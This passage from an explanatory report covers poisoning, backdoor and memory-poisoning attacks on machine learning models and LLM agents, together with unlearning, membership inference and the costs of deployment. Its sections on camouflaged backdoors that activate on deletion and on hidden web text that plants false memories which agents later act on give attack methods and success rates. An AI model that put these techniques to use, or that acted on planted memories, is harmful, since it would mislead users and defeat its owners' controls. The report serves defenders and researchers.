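With 250 documents, the chance that a given shard contains none of them is (19/20)²⁵⁰, or about 3 in a million, so the owner will almost certainly have to retrain all 20 models. Starting from the saved copies would avoid only about 1% of the work, because with 50 slices per shard, the earliest bad document in a shard would on average fall in about the fifth slice.

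Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding saves time only while there are fewer than about three deletions per shard, which matches the 60 documents in the table. Leaving half the shards untouched by 250 deletions would take about 360 shards. In their experiments, accuracy fell noticeably beyond 20 shards even on simple tasks, because each model had too little data. On ImageNet, 20 shards made 39 deletions only 1.36 times faster and lowered top-five accuracy (how often the right label is among the model's top five answers) by 19 percentage points. In another test, with 10 shards, starting from a model already trained on public data reduced such losses to between one and four points.

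Grouping the data can help more than adding shards. Bourtoule and colleagues simulated a company with users in three countries, one of which produced far more deletion requests than the others. Putting the users most likely to ask for deletion into a few small shards reduced the expected retraining and lowered accuracy by about one point. To limit poison, an owner could keep all the data from each website or contributor in a single shard. If all 250 documents came from one source, the owner would have to retrain only one model, and the poison would have influenced only one vote in 20. This wouldn't help much against an attacker who posts comments all over the web.

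Sharding might also prevent some backdoors. If 250 poisoned documents were spread over 20 shards, each model would train on only 12 or 13, and Souly and colleagues' attack failed with 100. If it still takes 250 to backdoor each model, the attacker would have to plant about 5,000. This is speculative, because Bourtoule and colleagues deliberately left poisoning out of their study. Also, 20 language models each trained on a twentieth of the data would probably be much worse than one trained on all of it.

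Exact unlearning is guaranteed only when people decide what to delete without first studying the published models. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) shows how to restore a guarantee when people do study them, by drawing each shard independently. An example may then be in several shards, so deleting it can mean retraining several models.

### Making deletion expensive

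Some unlearning methods are fast only on average, and an attacker can supply data that makes them slow. Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld (2022), in *Hard to Forget*, attacked a method called certified removal, which works for simple linear models. The owner adds random noise during training, then handles each deletion with a quick approximate correction to the weights. Every correction leaves a small error, which the noise hides. The method keeps a running upper limit, β, on the total error and retrains from scratch once β exceeds

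σε / √(2 ln(1.5/δ)),

where σ is the size of the noise. The numbers ε and δ are the tolerances in the definition of unlearning that Yoon and colleagues give.

The attacker makes small changes to examples so that deleting them adds as much as possible to β. They submit these examples as ordinary users and later ask to have them deleted one by one. When the task was to tell handwritten 3s from 8s, the owner could normally handle about 132 deletions before retraining. With the attacker's examples, that number fell to about eight. On three other datasets, it fell by between 67% and 79%. The model's accuracy hardly changed, so ordinary performance tests would not have revealed the attack.

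Retraining takes about 1,000 times as long as a quick correction. If a correction takes 1 unit of time, the attack raises the average time per deletion from about 8.5 units to 110, a 13-fold increase that is still far less than retraining for every request. At the same rates, 500 requests would force about 55 retrainings instead of four. The harm doesn't last, because each request also removes one of the attacker's examples, and the attacker has to submit more data to continue.

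The attack takes some expertise but little inside information. In the stronger version, the attacker can see the model and the other users' data, but the attack worked just as well when Marchant and colleagues gave the attacker only the model's design and some similar data. They tested the attack only on logistic regression. Methods whose running time doesn't depend on the data are immune.

Owners can defend against this by adding more noise or by training the model to depend less on individual examples, but both lower accuracy. In one such setting, the model handled 512 of the attacker's deletions between retrainings, but its accuracy was about 92% instead of 95%. Owners could also reject examples with an unusually large influence on the model, although this would exclude some legitimate examples. Where the law allows some delay, a simpler option is to collect requests and retrain once for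 the whole batch.

### Deletions that switch on a backdoor

An attacker can also hide poison behind other data, then request that data's deletion. Suppose a spammer supplies ten emails with a trigger phrase labelled "wanted" and ten copies labelled "spam". The two sets push the phrase's weight in opposite directions, so the filter learns nothing from them about the phrase. When the spammer has the second set deleted, the owner retrains with only the first set left, and the backdoor appears. In *Hidden Poison*, Di, Douglas and colleagues (2022) show that the two sets cancel exactly for a simple linear loss.

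Contradictory labels are easy to spot, so the attack on neural networks keeps all the labels correct and uses Geiping and colleagues' gradient matching for both the poison and the camouflage. To make the camouflage, the attacker slightly alters images from the target picture's correct class so that training on them pushes the model back towards the right answer.

The attack works even if the owner deletes the camouflage perfectly by retraining from scratch. Better unlearning is no defence, because the attacker wants the model to forget the camouflage. The attacker also chooses when to request the deletion. Di and colleagues give the example of a social network whose filter starts to pass an indecent picture of a politician just before an election.

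On CIFAR-10, the camouflage hid a working poison at least 70% of the time for four network designs and about 30% of the time for two others, with poison and camouflage each equal to 0.6% of the clean data. The attack was weaker on larger images. In one set of five trials, the poison worked in two and the camouflage hid it in one of those, although the attacker had altered about 13% of the training images. The attacker has to know the model's design and be able to calculate gradients on a similar trained model, though the attack also worked on other designs.

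Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Attacks via Machine Unlearning*, created a backdoor without any poison or camouflage. One of the unlearning methods they attacked deletes images by gradient ascent. The attacker searches their own unaltered images for a set whose deletion would move the model's weights in a direction that helps create the backdoor, and at the same time searches for a faint pattern to use as the trigger. *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning*, a survey, uses the term "direct unlearning attacks" for attacks like this, which need no preparation during training.

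An attacker supplied 10% of CIFAR-10 and then had about 1,050 images deleted. The attack succeeded 72.3% of the time, and the model's accuracy fell from 91.0% to 87.1%. With random deletions and a random trigger, the success rate was 1.8%. Because both the deletions and the trigger differed, this comparison doesn't show how much the deletions contributed. Some of the 72.3% may also be ordinary evasion, in which the trigger would fool the model even without the deletions.

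The attack also requires a lot of access. Few people supply a tenth of anyone's training data, and the attacker in this test could see the whole model. When Liu and colleagues let the attacker see only the model's answers, success ranged from 22% to 65%, even though the attacker held 40% of the data. In a second version, the attacker poisons up to 1% of the images and uses deletions to strengthen the backdoor. With 1% poisoned, the backdoor was already active before any deletion, and its trigger worked 37.4% of the time.

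### A quieter backdoor

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design*, combined camouflage with a backdoor that works on any image containing the trigger. Their attacker adds 500 poisoned and 1,500 camouflage images, all correctly labelled, to CIFAR-10 and later asks the owner to delete 250 of the camouflage images. Two neural networks generate the changes to the images. The attacker trains these networks by repeatedly simulating the owner's training and the later deletion on a surrogate model.

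| How the owner deletes the images | Attack success before | Attack success after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent on the deleted images | 12.7% | 87.9% | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Estimating and offsetting their influence | 13.7% | 87.0% | 93.4% | 80.8% |
| Sharded training with two shards | 8.9% | 89.0% | 91.4% | 90.8% |

Gradient ascent not only removes a camouflage image's effect but also pushes the model in the opposite direction, here towards the backdoor. This probably explains why deleting one camouflage image in six was enough. When Zhao and colleagues instead deleted the unaltered originals of the same 250 images, attack success still rose to 36.8%. About a third of the increase may therefore come from the disruption gradient ascent causes, whatever the owner deletes.

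The result for sharded training is harder to explain. Retraining should produce a model trained on 500 poisoned images and 1,250 camouflage images. In a separate test without shards, models trained with 1,000 and 1,500 camouflage images had success rates of 21.8% and 12.7% before any deletion, so the rate here should fall between those two, not reach 89.0%. The 250 deleted images may have been far more effective, image for image, at hiding the poison than the rest, or how the poison was distributed across the two shards may have mattered. Until someone explains the gap, the results for the two approximate methods are easier to trust.

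The attack worked even when the surrogate's design differed from the target's, and it mostly worked when the owner used a different unlearning method from the one the attacker had simulated. *ReVeil* (Alam, Lamri and Maniatakos, 2025) assumes even less access. The attacker has only their own data and the right to have it deleted, but must use false labels, which a person checking the data might notice. All these experiments used image classifiers, so it is unclear how well such attacks would work on a language model.

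### What an owner can do about hostile requests

Standard backdoor defences did poorly. Zhao and colleagues tried removing the neurons that clean images rarely activate, but this ruined the model's accuracy before it weakened the backdoor. They also tried STRIP, which blends a suspicious image with clean ones and checks whether the model's answer stays unusually stable, but it could not reliably separate triggered images from clean ones. In Liu and colleagues' tests, two programs that look for poisoned training images also failed to stop their attack.

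Mixing the attacker's deletion requests with honest users' doesn't weaken the attack much either. Liu and colleagues still measured an attack success rate of about 75% when 60% of the deleted images came from honest users.

Controls on who can supply and delete data look more promising, although none of these experiments measured how well they work. A limit on how much each person can contribute would stop attackers who need to supply a tenth of the training set. Owners can also refuse to delete records that the requester didn't supply, a kind of deletion that one earlier attack relied on. When somebody asks to delete part of their data, the owner could delete all of it, including any poison. An attacker can get around these rules with several accounts, but that takes more effort and leaves more traces.

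Owners should also test a model after each batch of deletions, as they would a new one. With the two approximate methods, the drop in accuracy of 10 points or more would be a warning, but deleting 250 ordinary images by gradient ascent also lowered accuracy by about seven points, so a drop alone doesn't identify an attack. With sharded training, accuracy barely fell. An owner who kept the model from before the deletion could compare the two on suspicious inputs, but privacy law may require the owner to erase that model along with the camouflage images, which are the best clue to the remaining poison.

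## Which harms last outside the attacked model?

Retraining and unlearning change only the weights of the owner's copy of the model. They don't correct a false note in an agent's memory, make an outsider forget a secret, or delete a copy of the model on somebody else's computer. An evasion attack leaves none of these behind because its technical effect ends with the altered input, but a decision it caused may remain in effect.

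### How false text gets into an agent's memory

A language model's weights don't change while people use it, so many agents keep a separate store of notes and documents. After a task, the agent or another program saves what seems worth keeping. Before the next task, a search picks the entries most relevant to the request and adds them to the model's input, where they look like ordinary background about the user.

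AgentPoison, an attack from 2024, exploits that search. The attacker puts malicious examples into the store and optimises a trigger so that queries containing the trigger retrieve those examples. The attack requires no fine-tuning of the model, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a success rate of at least 80% with less than 0.1% of the store poisoned. But the attacker must write to the store directly and get the trigger into a later query.

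Later attacks need less access. In MINJA, presented at a machine learning conference in 2025, the attacker only sends ordinary queries, and the agent writes the malicious records itself. According to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, MINJA planted records more than 95% of the time, and the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time. The article also reports that a January 2026 paper described the test conditions as idealised.

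The security company Forcepoint published a threat model in August 2026 in which the attacker never contacts the agent at all. Faizan, in *Beyond Prompt Injection*, describes an attack on a company's travel assistant:

1. The attacker publishes a web page about travel disruption. Text that human readers can't see names a fake company as the official emergency booking provider.
2. The assistant's browser tool extracts all the text on the page, hidden or not, and passes it to the model.
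3. The assistant saves the claim as a useful fact.
4. A month later, the user's flight is cancelled and the user asks what to do. The search finds the saved entry, and the assistant recommends the fake company.

The attacker does nothing after the first step. Forcepoint's demonstration is a short program that uses keyword rules instead of a language model, so it shows how the attack works but doesn't measure how often real assistants would save such a claim.

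*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) separately measured each stage of attacks that used documents designed to plant a false memory about the user. The figures below are for memories meant to change an agent's actions, in assistants that write their own notes. The last two columns cover later tasks on a related subject.

| Model | Agent saved the false memory | Search retrieved it | Agent acted on it once retrieved |
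|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 81.0% | 95% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 95% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% |

An attack has to pass all three stages to succeed. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, multiplying the three rates gives an overall success rate of about 4%, almost entirely because the model seldom saved the false memory. Across the six models tested, the overall rate ranged from 3% to 66% on tasks related to the false memory and was at most 5% on unrelated tasks. A false memory about file uploads, for example, does little until the user wants to upload a file.

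Pulipaka and colleagues also tried some attacks by hand on public chat services and planted the memory in 24 of 25 cases on both ChatGPT and Claude. This shows that the problem exists in real products, but they chose attacks that had already worked, so the figure doesn't measure how common it is.

A single email can plant a false memory in an AI agent. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) counted an attack as successful only if the agent saved the false memory, didn't tell the user, and later acted on it. On 56 test cases, their attacks succeeded 87.5% of the time against the OpenClaw agent running GPT-5.4, and 71.4% of the time against an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6. The attacker needed no access to the victim's agent, but the preparation took expertise. Zhang and colleagues built a stand-in agent and trained a language model against it to write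 the emails. After that training, each new email takes very little work.

The user's habits also affect whether false text lasts. In *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026), false content already in the agent's short-term context affected a new session 17.8% to 75.6% of the time, depending on how the agent was prompted to save its work.

### How long a false entry keeps working

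An agent that reads a malicious instruction to forward invoices may leak only one invoice if it has no memory, but it may leak every later invoice if it saves the instruction as the user's preference. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, use this example to explain why they followed agents through sequences of up to 60 tasks. They added one malicious instruction to something the agent read, usually during the first task, then let the agent continue with ordinary work.

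The table shows results for five memory systems, all with the GPT-5.6 Luna model and instructions that another model had refined for each system.

| Memory system | Later tasks in which the agent followed the instruction | Poisoned retrievals that included later entries | Later tasks affected when the memory was already full of ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letta | 46.3% | 53.5% | 0% |
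| A-MEM | 44.0% | 62.8% | 4.7% |
| Memora | 29.8% | 52.3% | 5.3% |
| Mem0 | 21.0% | 46.1% | 2.6% |
| Graphiti | 9.3% | 37.3% | 1.5% |

Graphiti stored the malicious instruction in every run but retrieved it for only 31% of later tasks, because its search returns short facts instead of the full record. In one run that Yang and colleagues inspected, the full record contained the instruction word for word, but the facts that the search returned left it out.

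The last column shows results from longer sequences that mixed banking, travel, office and messaging tasks, run after about 50 sessions of harmless conversation. Part of the drop comes from the mix of tasks, but the older memory entries also competed with the poisoned one in searches. Letta's results changed most. In mixed sequences without those conversations, it still followed the attacker's instruction in about 15% of tasks more than 30 tasks after the poisoning, while the effect faded in the other four systems. The effect probably lasted because Letta includes a small block of core memory in every prompt. When the memory was already full, the instruction usually didn't get into that block.

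These durations are measured in tasks, not days. An agent that checks email every hour could complete 60 tasks in less than three days, while a travel assistant might take years.

### When deleting the entry is enough

An owner can delete a false memory without retraining anything. In *MemPoison*, Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) deleted the poisoned records from the memory store and reran the search and the model. Between 90.5% and 96.4% of the answers that had followed the poisoned records returned to normal.

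But Gao and colleagues knew which records to delete. In *MemSecBench*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave agents only a general request to clean up their memory, without identifying the false entry. The agents removed or neutralised it while keeping all the required good memories in 56.1% of successfully poisoned cases. The two tests also define success differently, but most of the gap between their results is probably because the poison is hard to find.

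Filters that check each entry before saving it can miss poison that looks harmless at the time. An attacker might tell an agent in three separate conversations that there are two servers for new software, that the newer one is faster, and that the newer one is at a certain address. Each statement is plausible, but together they lead the agent to send the company's software to the attacker. In Gao and colleagues' tests, a consistency check cut the success rate of openly false single entries from 51.0% to 4.0%. Poison split across several entries still succeeded 22.7% of the time, and entries that take effect only in a particular situation succeeded 26.3% of the time.

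Deleting the original false entry may not remove all of the poison. When an agent acts on a false memory, it may write a new note about what it did. The third column of the table above gives the share of poisoned retrievals that included at least one such later entry, or an older one that the system had rewritten. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* also warns that poison can remain in summaries, search indexes and copies.

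Some systems mark an outdated entry as invalid instead of deleting it, which is useful for audits. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, gave five memory systems a withdrawn company policy and its replacement. Two returned both policies to the agent and always ranked the withdrawn one first. The agents then took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials. One of the two systems, mem0, did this only after the researchers changed a setting. These entries were the owner's own old rules, not an attacker's text, but an owner who marks poisoned entries as invalid could have the same problem.

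The software can also make records hard to delete. Munirathinam (2026) notes in *memorywire* that the memory system Cognee doesn't reveal its internal record numbers through its public interface for adding data, so other programs can't delete individual records.

### Why records of origin matter

A provenance record shows where an entry came from. Faizan suggests storing the source, its type, the date and whether the user has confirmed the claim. If the travel page turns out to be malicious, the owner can delete everything that came from it, including entries nobody had suspected. Munirathinam found that the provenance field helped most in recovering a poisoned store, though he tested his own storage format on his own benchmark.

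When the system rewrites text, it has to keep the record of where that text came from. If it merges a claim from the travel page into a trusted note about the user's job, and the merged note lists only the trusted source, a search for text from the travel page will miss the claim. If the note lists both sources, deleting it also removes the good information, so somebody has to edit it by hand.

Agents can also use an entry's origin to decide whether to save or share it. In *Forget to Improve* (2026), an agent that judged entries only by their apparent usefulness followed injected instructions about 80% of the time. Considering origin as well reduced this to zero. In a simulated group of agents, it also cut the share of poisoned entries that agents forwarded from 73% to 3%. Forging an entry's origin weakened the protection, and the experiments used only small models. Checking origin would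 not have caught the withdrawn policies in Shen and colleagues' work, because those came from a trusted source.

Stricter scoring of entries can also reject harmless ones. Forcepoint's demonstration adds 25 points if the user hasn't confirmed an entry and another 25 if the entry contains a word such as "booking" or "support", and it rejects anything with 50 points or more. It would therefore reject an unconfirmed note that the user likes an aisle seat when booking flights.

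An owner without good records can still look for the cause after something goes wrong. *MemAudit* (2026) describes a method that estimates how much each memory contributed to a harmful answer, looks for entries that don't fit the rest, and ranks the suspicious ones for removal. The method made attacks substantially less successful in two test settings, but it can be used only after someone notices the harm.

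### Information that an attacker has already learned

Repairing a model doesn't erase what someone has already learned from it. If an attacker has used membership inference to learn that a woman's record helped train a model of HIV patients, the attacker will still know her diagnosis after the model is retrained without her record, and she can't change it as she could a leaked password.

Because this harm is permanent, it is important to know how often such attacks succeed. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) examines 13 well-known attacks on classifiers and sorts them mainly by how many extra models the attacker must train and how many queries the attacker must make per record.

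| Cost level | Extra models | Queries per record | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | None | Up to 100 | 2 |
| Moderate | One | Up to 500 | 3 |
| High | Two or more, or one costly model to interpret the answers | Any number | 8 |

The attacks that need little computation are simple threshold tests. LiRA, one of the most accurate attacks, requires training 32 to 256 extra models, and Jebreel and colleagues consider it too computationally demanding for most realistic situations.

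Cost is only one of their doubts. Researchers usually test attacks on a set of records in which half are members of the training data, while in reality most people are not. One attack in the review correctly flags 7.3% of members and wrongly flags 0.1% of non-members. Suppose an attacker tests 10,000 people:

| Members among the 10,000 | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
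|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 365 | 5 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 73 | 9 | 89% |
| 100 | 7 | 10 | 42% |

Jebreel and colleagues assume that 10% of the records an attack tests are members, meaning they were in the model's training data, and require at least 95% of the records it flags to be members. Only 16 of 61 combinations of attack and dataset met this standard. Many tests used models that were much less accurate than the best available, or that had memorised their training data unusually closely, which makes members easier to recognise. No attack met all of the review's conditions for effectiveness, so they conclude that membership inference is a weak threat in practice and rarely justifies defences that make models less accurate.

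The review's standard is strict in ways that affect its conclusion. RMIA, a recent attack, produced no false positives on CIFAR-10 against a model that, by the review's definition, hadn't memorised its data too closely. It failed the standard partly because the model was 92.4% accurate, about two percentage points below the review's cut-off, though many companies would happily use such a model. RMIA also found only about 2% of the members, but for those few people the disclosure would be permanent.

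The effort levels also depend on the target and on the tools available to the attacker. Training several extra models takes a lot of compute if the target is large, but not if it is a small classifier, and agents such as AttackPilot can now do the work for people without expertise.

The main disagreement is about how certain an attacker has to be. Jebreel and colleagues argue that a person can plausibly deny membership unless the attack is almost never wrong. That is a reasonable standard for proof, but an insurer or employer who wants to avoid people with a certain illness might act on an 89% chance. The review also acknowledges that uncertain results can give an attacker leads to follow up.

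### Deletion can reveal what the owner deleted

Unlearning can reveal that a record was in a model's training data. In Chen, Zhang and colleagues' *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (2021), the attacker queries a model about a record before and after the model's owner deletes it from the training data. Suppose a hospital's model is 97% confident about a patient's record before the deletion and 80% confident afterwards, while its confidence about records it never trained on barely changes. The drop suggests that the patient's record was in the original data and that the patient has since asked for it to be removed.

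The attacker deletes records from surrogate models, notes how the answers change, and then trains a classifier to recognise the pattern. On a decision tree that had not memorised its data, ordinary membership inference did little better than guessing, with an AUC close to 0.5, but comparing the model before and after the deletion raised the AUC to 0.89. The AUC is the chance that an attack ranks a randomly chosen deleted record above a randomly chosen one that was never in the data.

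Better unlearning doesn't prevent this, because the attack works even when the owner retrains the model from scratch. Deleting several records together doesn't prevent it either, although most of the tests involved a single record.

The attack works only if the attacker saved the model's answers from before the deletion, so the owner has to limit what those answers reveal from the start. Chen and colleagues found three effective defences: returning only the predicted label, smoothing the confidence scores, and adding noise during training to limit the influence of any one record. Returning only the highest confidence score was not enough.

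### Copies and descendants

Once other people have downloaded a model's weights, its publisher can only ask them to stop using it. Suppose 1,000 organisations have downloaded a model that turns out to contain a backdoor. If a warning reaches 70% of them and 80% of those act on it, 440 will still be using the model. Some of the 1,000 may also have shared fine-tuned versions under other names, and users of those versions would have no reason to think the warning applies to them.

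Models fine-tuned from a backdoored model can inherit the backdoor, as Zhan and colleagues' coding models did even after fine-tuning on clean data. Owners of affected models have to repeat the fine-tuning on a clean original, which is practical if they kept their training data and a record of which model they started from.

A developer can also train a new model on another model's answers (distillation). The new model doesn't inherit any weights, so what passes to it depends on what those answers contain. A bias that needs no trigger appears in ordinary answers, and the new model can learn it by imitation. In Lai and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-8B learned to praise a 3D printer brand in much this way, but Claude Haiku 4.5 didn't.

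A backdoor with a rare trigger is probably less likely to spread this way, because the original model behaves normally whenever the trigger is absent. A common trigger, such as the company name in Hu and colleagues' backdoor, is riskier because it could easily occur in the prompts a developer uses for distillation. The original model's answers would then include the attacker's command, and the new model would train on it. Filtering out such commands would not remove any subtler patterns that the answers carry over from the original model.

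Downloaded copies of a model also make the leaks from unlearning harder to prevent. The attacker in Chen and colleagues' study can test a record only if they saved the model's answer for it before the deletion. Someone who downloaded the weights still has the earlier model, and can compare its answer for any record with the new version's at any time.

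## How should effort and persistence bear on whether to deploy a model?

An owner deciding whether to deploy a model has to compare attacks that happen often and do little harm with attacks that happen rarely but do harm for months. The published risk scores leave out duration, but a rough estimate in dollars can include it:

expected yearly loss = successful attacks per year × (daily harm × days until removal + repair cost).

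Attacker effort mostly affects the number of attacks, because fewer people attempt an attack that takes more skill, access or money. Persistence affects how many days the harm lasts and how much the repair costs.

### A worked example

Suppose an online shop uses a model to approve refunds, and fraudsters get 200 altered claims past it each year, at $500 each. These figures are invented. The harm from each claim ends with the payment and leaves nothing in the model to repair, so the expected annual loss is 200 × $500 = $100,000.

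The shop also estimates a 2% chance per year that somebody plants a backdoor in the model. The backdoor would cost $20,000 a day for the 90 days it takes to find and remove, plus $3 million for retraining. The expected loss is

0.02 × ($20,000 × 90 + $3,000,000) = $96,000.

Evasion is therefore the slightly bigger problem, but the backdoor would be bigger if removing it took more than 100 days. If the shop had kept a clean earlier version of the model and could repair the damage for $100,000, the backdoor would have to last more than 245 days to be the bigger problem.

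Suppose the shop can afford only one of four precautions. The table shows how much each would save per year under three sets of assumptions.

| Precaution | 90 days, $3 million repair | 90 days, $1 million repair | 365 days, $3 million repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra checks on claims, which halve successful evasions | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Vetting training data, which halves the chance of a backdoor | $48,000 | $28,000 | $103,000 |
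| Monitoring, which cuts the time to removal to 30 days | $24,000 | $24,000 | $134,000 |
| Keeping clean saved versions, which cuts the repair cost to $100,000 | $58,000 | $18,000 | $58,000 |

The best choice differs between columns. With the original figures, the shop should keep clean saved versions, although this doesn't prevent any attacks. With cheaper retraining, it should concentrate on defending against evasion, and if backdoors tend to last a year, it should pay for monitoring.

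### Where the estimate breaks down

The number of attacks is hard to estimate. For evasion, Raff and colleagues recommend carefully checking a random sample of the model's decisions. If 3,000 checked decisions include no attacks, attacks probably make up less than 0.1% of all the model's decisions. Sampling won't reveal a backdoor if nobody has used its trigger yet.

Raff and colleagues also looked for real cases in which an attacker without full knowledge of a system had poisoned its model, and found none. They put the chance of poisoning, and therefore the expected loss, at about zero, although they rate the loss from a successful attack as large. But a small chance of a large loss can still matter. In the shop's case, nobody has the data to say whether the chance of a backdoor is closer to 0.5%, which means an expected loss of $24,000 a year, or 8%, which means $384,000.

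Daily harm and duration also depend on each other, so multiplying their averages can give the wrong answer. Suppose half of all backdoors are conspicuous and cost $39,000 a day but last only 10 days, while the other half cost $1,000 a day and last 170 days. The averages are still $20,000 and 90 days, which multiply to $1.8 million, but the average harm is $280,000. If the more damaging backdoors were instead the ones that lasted 170 days, as a skilled attacker would intend, the average harm would be about $3.3 million.

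The estimate also assumes that the first repair works. If each attempt had a 50% chance of success and each failure meant another 90 days of harm and another $3 million, the shop would need two attempts on average, and the expected loss would double to $192,000.

An average also doesn't show how bad the worst case is. The shop can budget for fraud that costs $100,000 a year, but a backdoor, which costs nothing in most years and $4.8 million in a bad one, might bankrupt it. At 2% a year, the chance of at least one backdoor in ten years is about 18%.

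The formula fails for harms that nobody can remove. If the model leaks a customer's medical purchases, there is no meaningful number of days until removal, and a dollar figure for the harm is mostly a guess. It is better to limit what the model may see or do to prevent such harms than to add them to the total.

### Is a more robust model worth the cost?

Raff and colleagues' limit on lost accuracy is very strict for the shop. The limit is A × p, the model's accuracy times the share of inputs that are attacks. The shop's model is 95% accurate and handles a million claims a year, so 200 successful evasions are 0.02% of its inputs. A robust model could therefore make at most 190 extra mistakes per million claims, and robust training usually lowers accuracy by far more than that.

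Robust training also takes more computing than ordinary training. Raff and colleagues write that it can easily take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much. They include this by calculating how costly an error has to be before robust training pays:

c > D / (A × p − z),

where c is the cost of one error, D is the extra cost of robust training and z is the loss of accuracy. (An earlier equation in their derivation has a wrong sign, but this result is correct.) For the units to match, D has to be the extra cost per prediction.

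Suppose ordinary training costs $1,000 and robust training costs 100 times as much, an extra $99,000. If A is 0.95, attacks make up 1% of inputs (p), and robust training lowers accuracy by half a percentage point (z), then A × p − z is 0.0045. With a million predictions, the extra training cost per prediction (D) is about 10 cents, and robust training pays if an error costs more than $22. With only 10,000 predictions, an error has to cost more than $2,200. If z is larger than A × p, robust training never pays under these assumptions.

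Retraining every few months, as Raff and colleagues advise, would multiply the cost of robust training. With four rounds a year, the threshold for a million predictions rises from $22 to $88. Most companies would therefore have to choose between frequent retraining and robust training.

The comparison has no term for duration, so it would be a poor guide to backdoors, where one successful attack can cause many errors.

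### Options for a model that may contain poison

An owner who suspects poison, perhaps because a data supplier has reported a break-in, has four main options.

| Option | What the owner must know | Cost | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold the model | How strong the suspicion is, and who already has copies | Lost income and delay | Copies elsewhere, leaked information, and poison still in the data |
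| Return to an earlier checkpoint | When the poison first entered | Repeating the later training | Any poison that entered before the checkpoint |
| Retrain without the poison | Nearly all the poisoned examples, or their sources | The full cost of training | Poison the owner missed |
| Deploy with narrow permissions, human approval and screening | Which actions the job requires, and which are dangerous | Staff time, delays and a less useful model | Anything harmful that the limits allow |

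Withholding the model requires the least technical knowledge, and it is the only option that completely stops new harm from the owner's copy. But if the owner trains the next model on the same data, that model may have the same backdoor.

Returning to a checkpoint works well if the owner knows when the poison entered training. Suppose training took 12 weeks and cost $3 million, and the owner saved a checkpoint every week. If the poison entered in week 10, the owner can restart from the end of week 9 and spend $750,000. If the owner knows only that it entered after week 5, they have to restart from the end of week 5 and spend $1.75 million.

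Raff and colleagues suggest narrowing this down by having the owner attach a cryptographic signature to each training example and its label, so that any later change to either invalidates the signature. An attacker can then affect only new data, either by altering it before anyone labels it or by getting hired as a labeller. Having several people label each example makes the second route harder. Signatures don't help with poisoned web pages, though, because the owner would be signing data that was already bad.

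Retraining is the most expensive repair, and it can fail if the owner has found only some of the poisoned data. It makes more sense when the owner can discard a whole source, such as everything from one contractor, than when they have to pick out individual examples.

The owner can limit what a model can do without knowing the trigger, or even whether there is a backdoor. Minnich and colleagues describe poisoned coding agents that run malicious code. An agent that can reach only a short list of approved web addresses can't download a script from an attacker's server, even if a backdoor makes it try. The same limit protects against malicious instructions in documents the agent reads.

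If an agent takes 500 actions a day and a person spends 30 seconds approving each one, the work takes more than four hours a day, and the reviewer will probably stop reading carefully. Requiring approval for only the riskiest 5% of actions cuts this to about 12 minutes, and automatic screening can check the rest. If screening stops 80% of harmful actions and a reviewer stops 90% of the remainder, 2% get through. But that assumes the two make unrelated mistakes, and an attacker can design a backdoor whose actions look ordinary to both.

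Limits on a model's permissions also reduce the harm per day without ending it. One action that gets through can have lasting effects, for example if the agent sends out a password. Narrow permissions do little against poisoning that makes an advice-only model recommend a certain company, because the model takes no actions that could be blocked. Once the owner has published the weights, other users can ignore the limits.

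### How strong does the suspicion have to be?

The choice depends partly on q, the probability that the model really contains a backdoor. Suppose the shop's model earns $10,000 a day before any losses from the backdoor, which would cost $20,000 a day. With strict limits, the model would earn $7,000 and a backdoor would cost $8,000. These figures are also invented. The expected daily results are:

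- full deployment: $10,000 − $20,000 × q
- limited deployment: $7,000 − $8,000 × q
- withholding: zero

Full deployment is best if q is below 25%, limited deployment is best between 25% and 87.5%, and withholding is best above that. At q = 40%, for example, full deployment earns $2,000 a day on average and limited deployment earns $3,800.

A clean model would earn $10,000 a day, which is $6,200 more than the limited one. If the repair works, a $100,000 return to a checkpoint pays for itself in about 16 days, while a $3 million retraining takes about 484 days. An owner who expects to replace the model within a year should therefore return to a clean checkpoint if one exists, and otherwise limit the model until its replacement is ready. If the backdoor could cause permanent harm, such as leaking medical records, the owner should withhold the model at a much lower q.

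### Why a good test score can't clear the model

A backdoor affects a test score only if the trigger appears in the test. Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents, for instance, never ran the malicious command on a standard set of requests. If one ordinary input in a million contains the trigger by chance, a test with 10,000 examples has about a 1% chance of including it, and one extra mistake would lower the score by only 0.01 percentage points. Once the model is in use, the attacker can supply the trigger as often as they like.

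The effect of a test on q depends on how differently clean and backdoored models perform on it. Suppose q is 40%. If 95% of clean models and 94% of backdoored models pass an ordinary accuracy test, a pass lowers q to

(0.40 × 0.94) / (0.40 × 0.94 + 0.60 × 0.95) = 39.7%.

The owner has learned almost nothing. But if a special test for backdoors passes only 20% of backdoored models and 95% of clean ones, a pass lowers q to about 12%, which would justify full deployment in the example above. It is hard to find a test that good and to know that it works on a backdoor nobody has seen before.

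### Has poisoning stopped a deployment?

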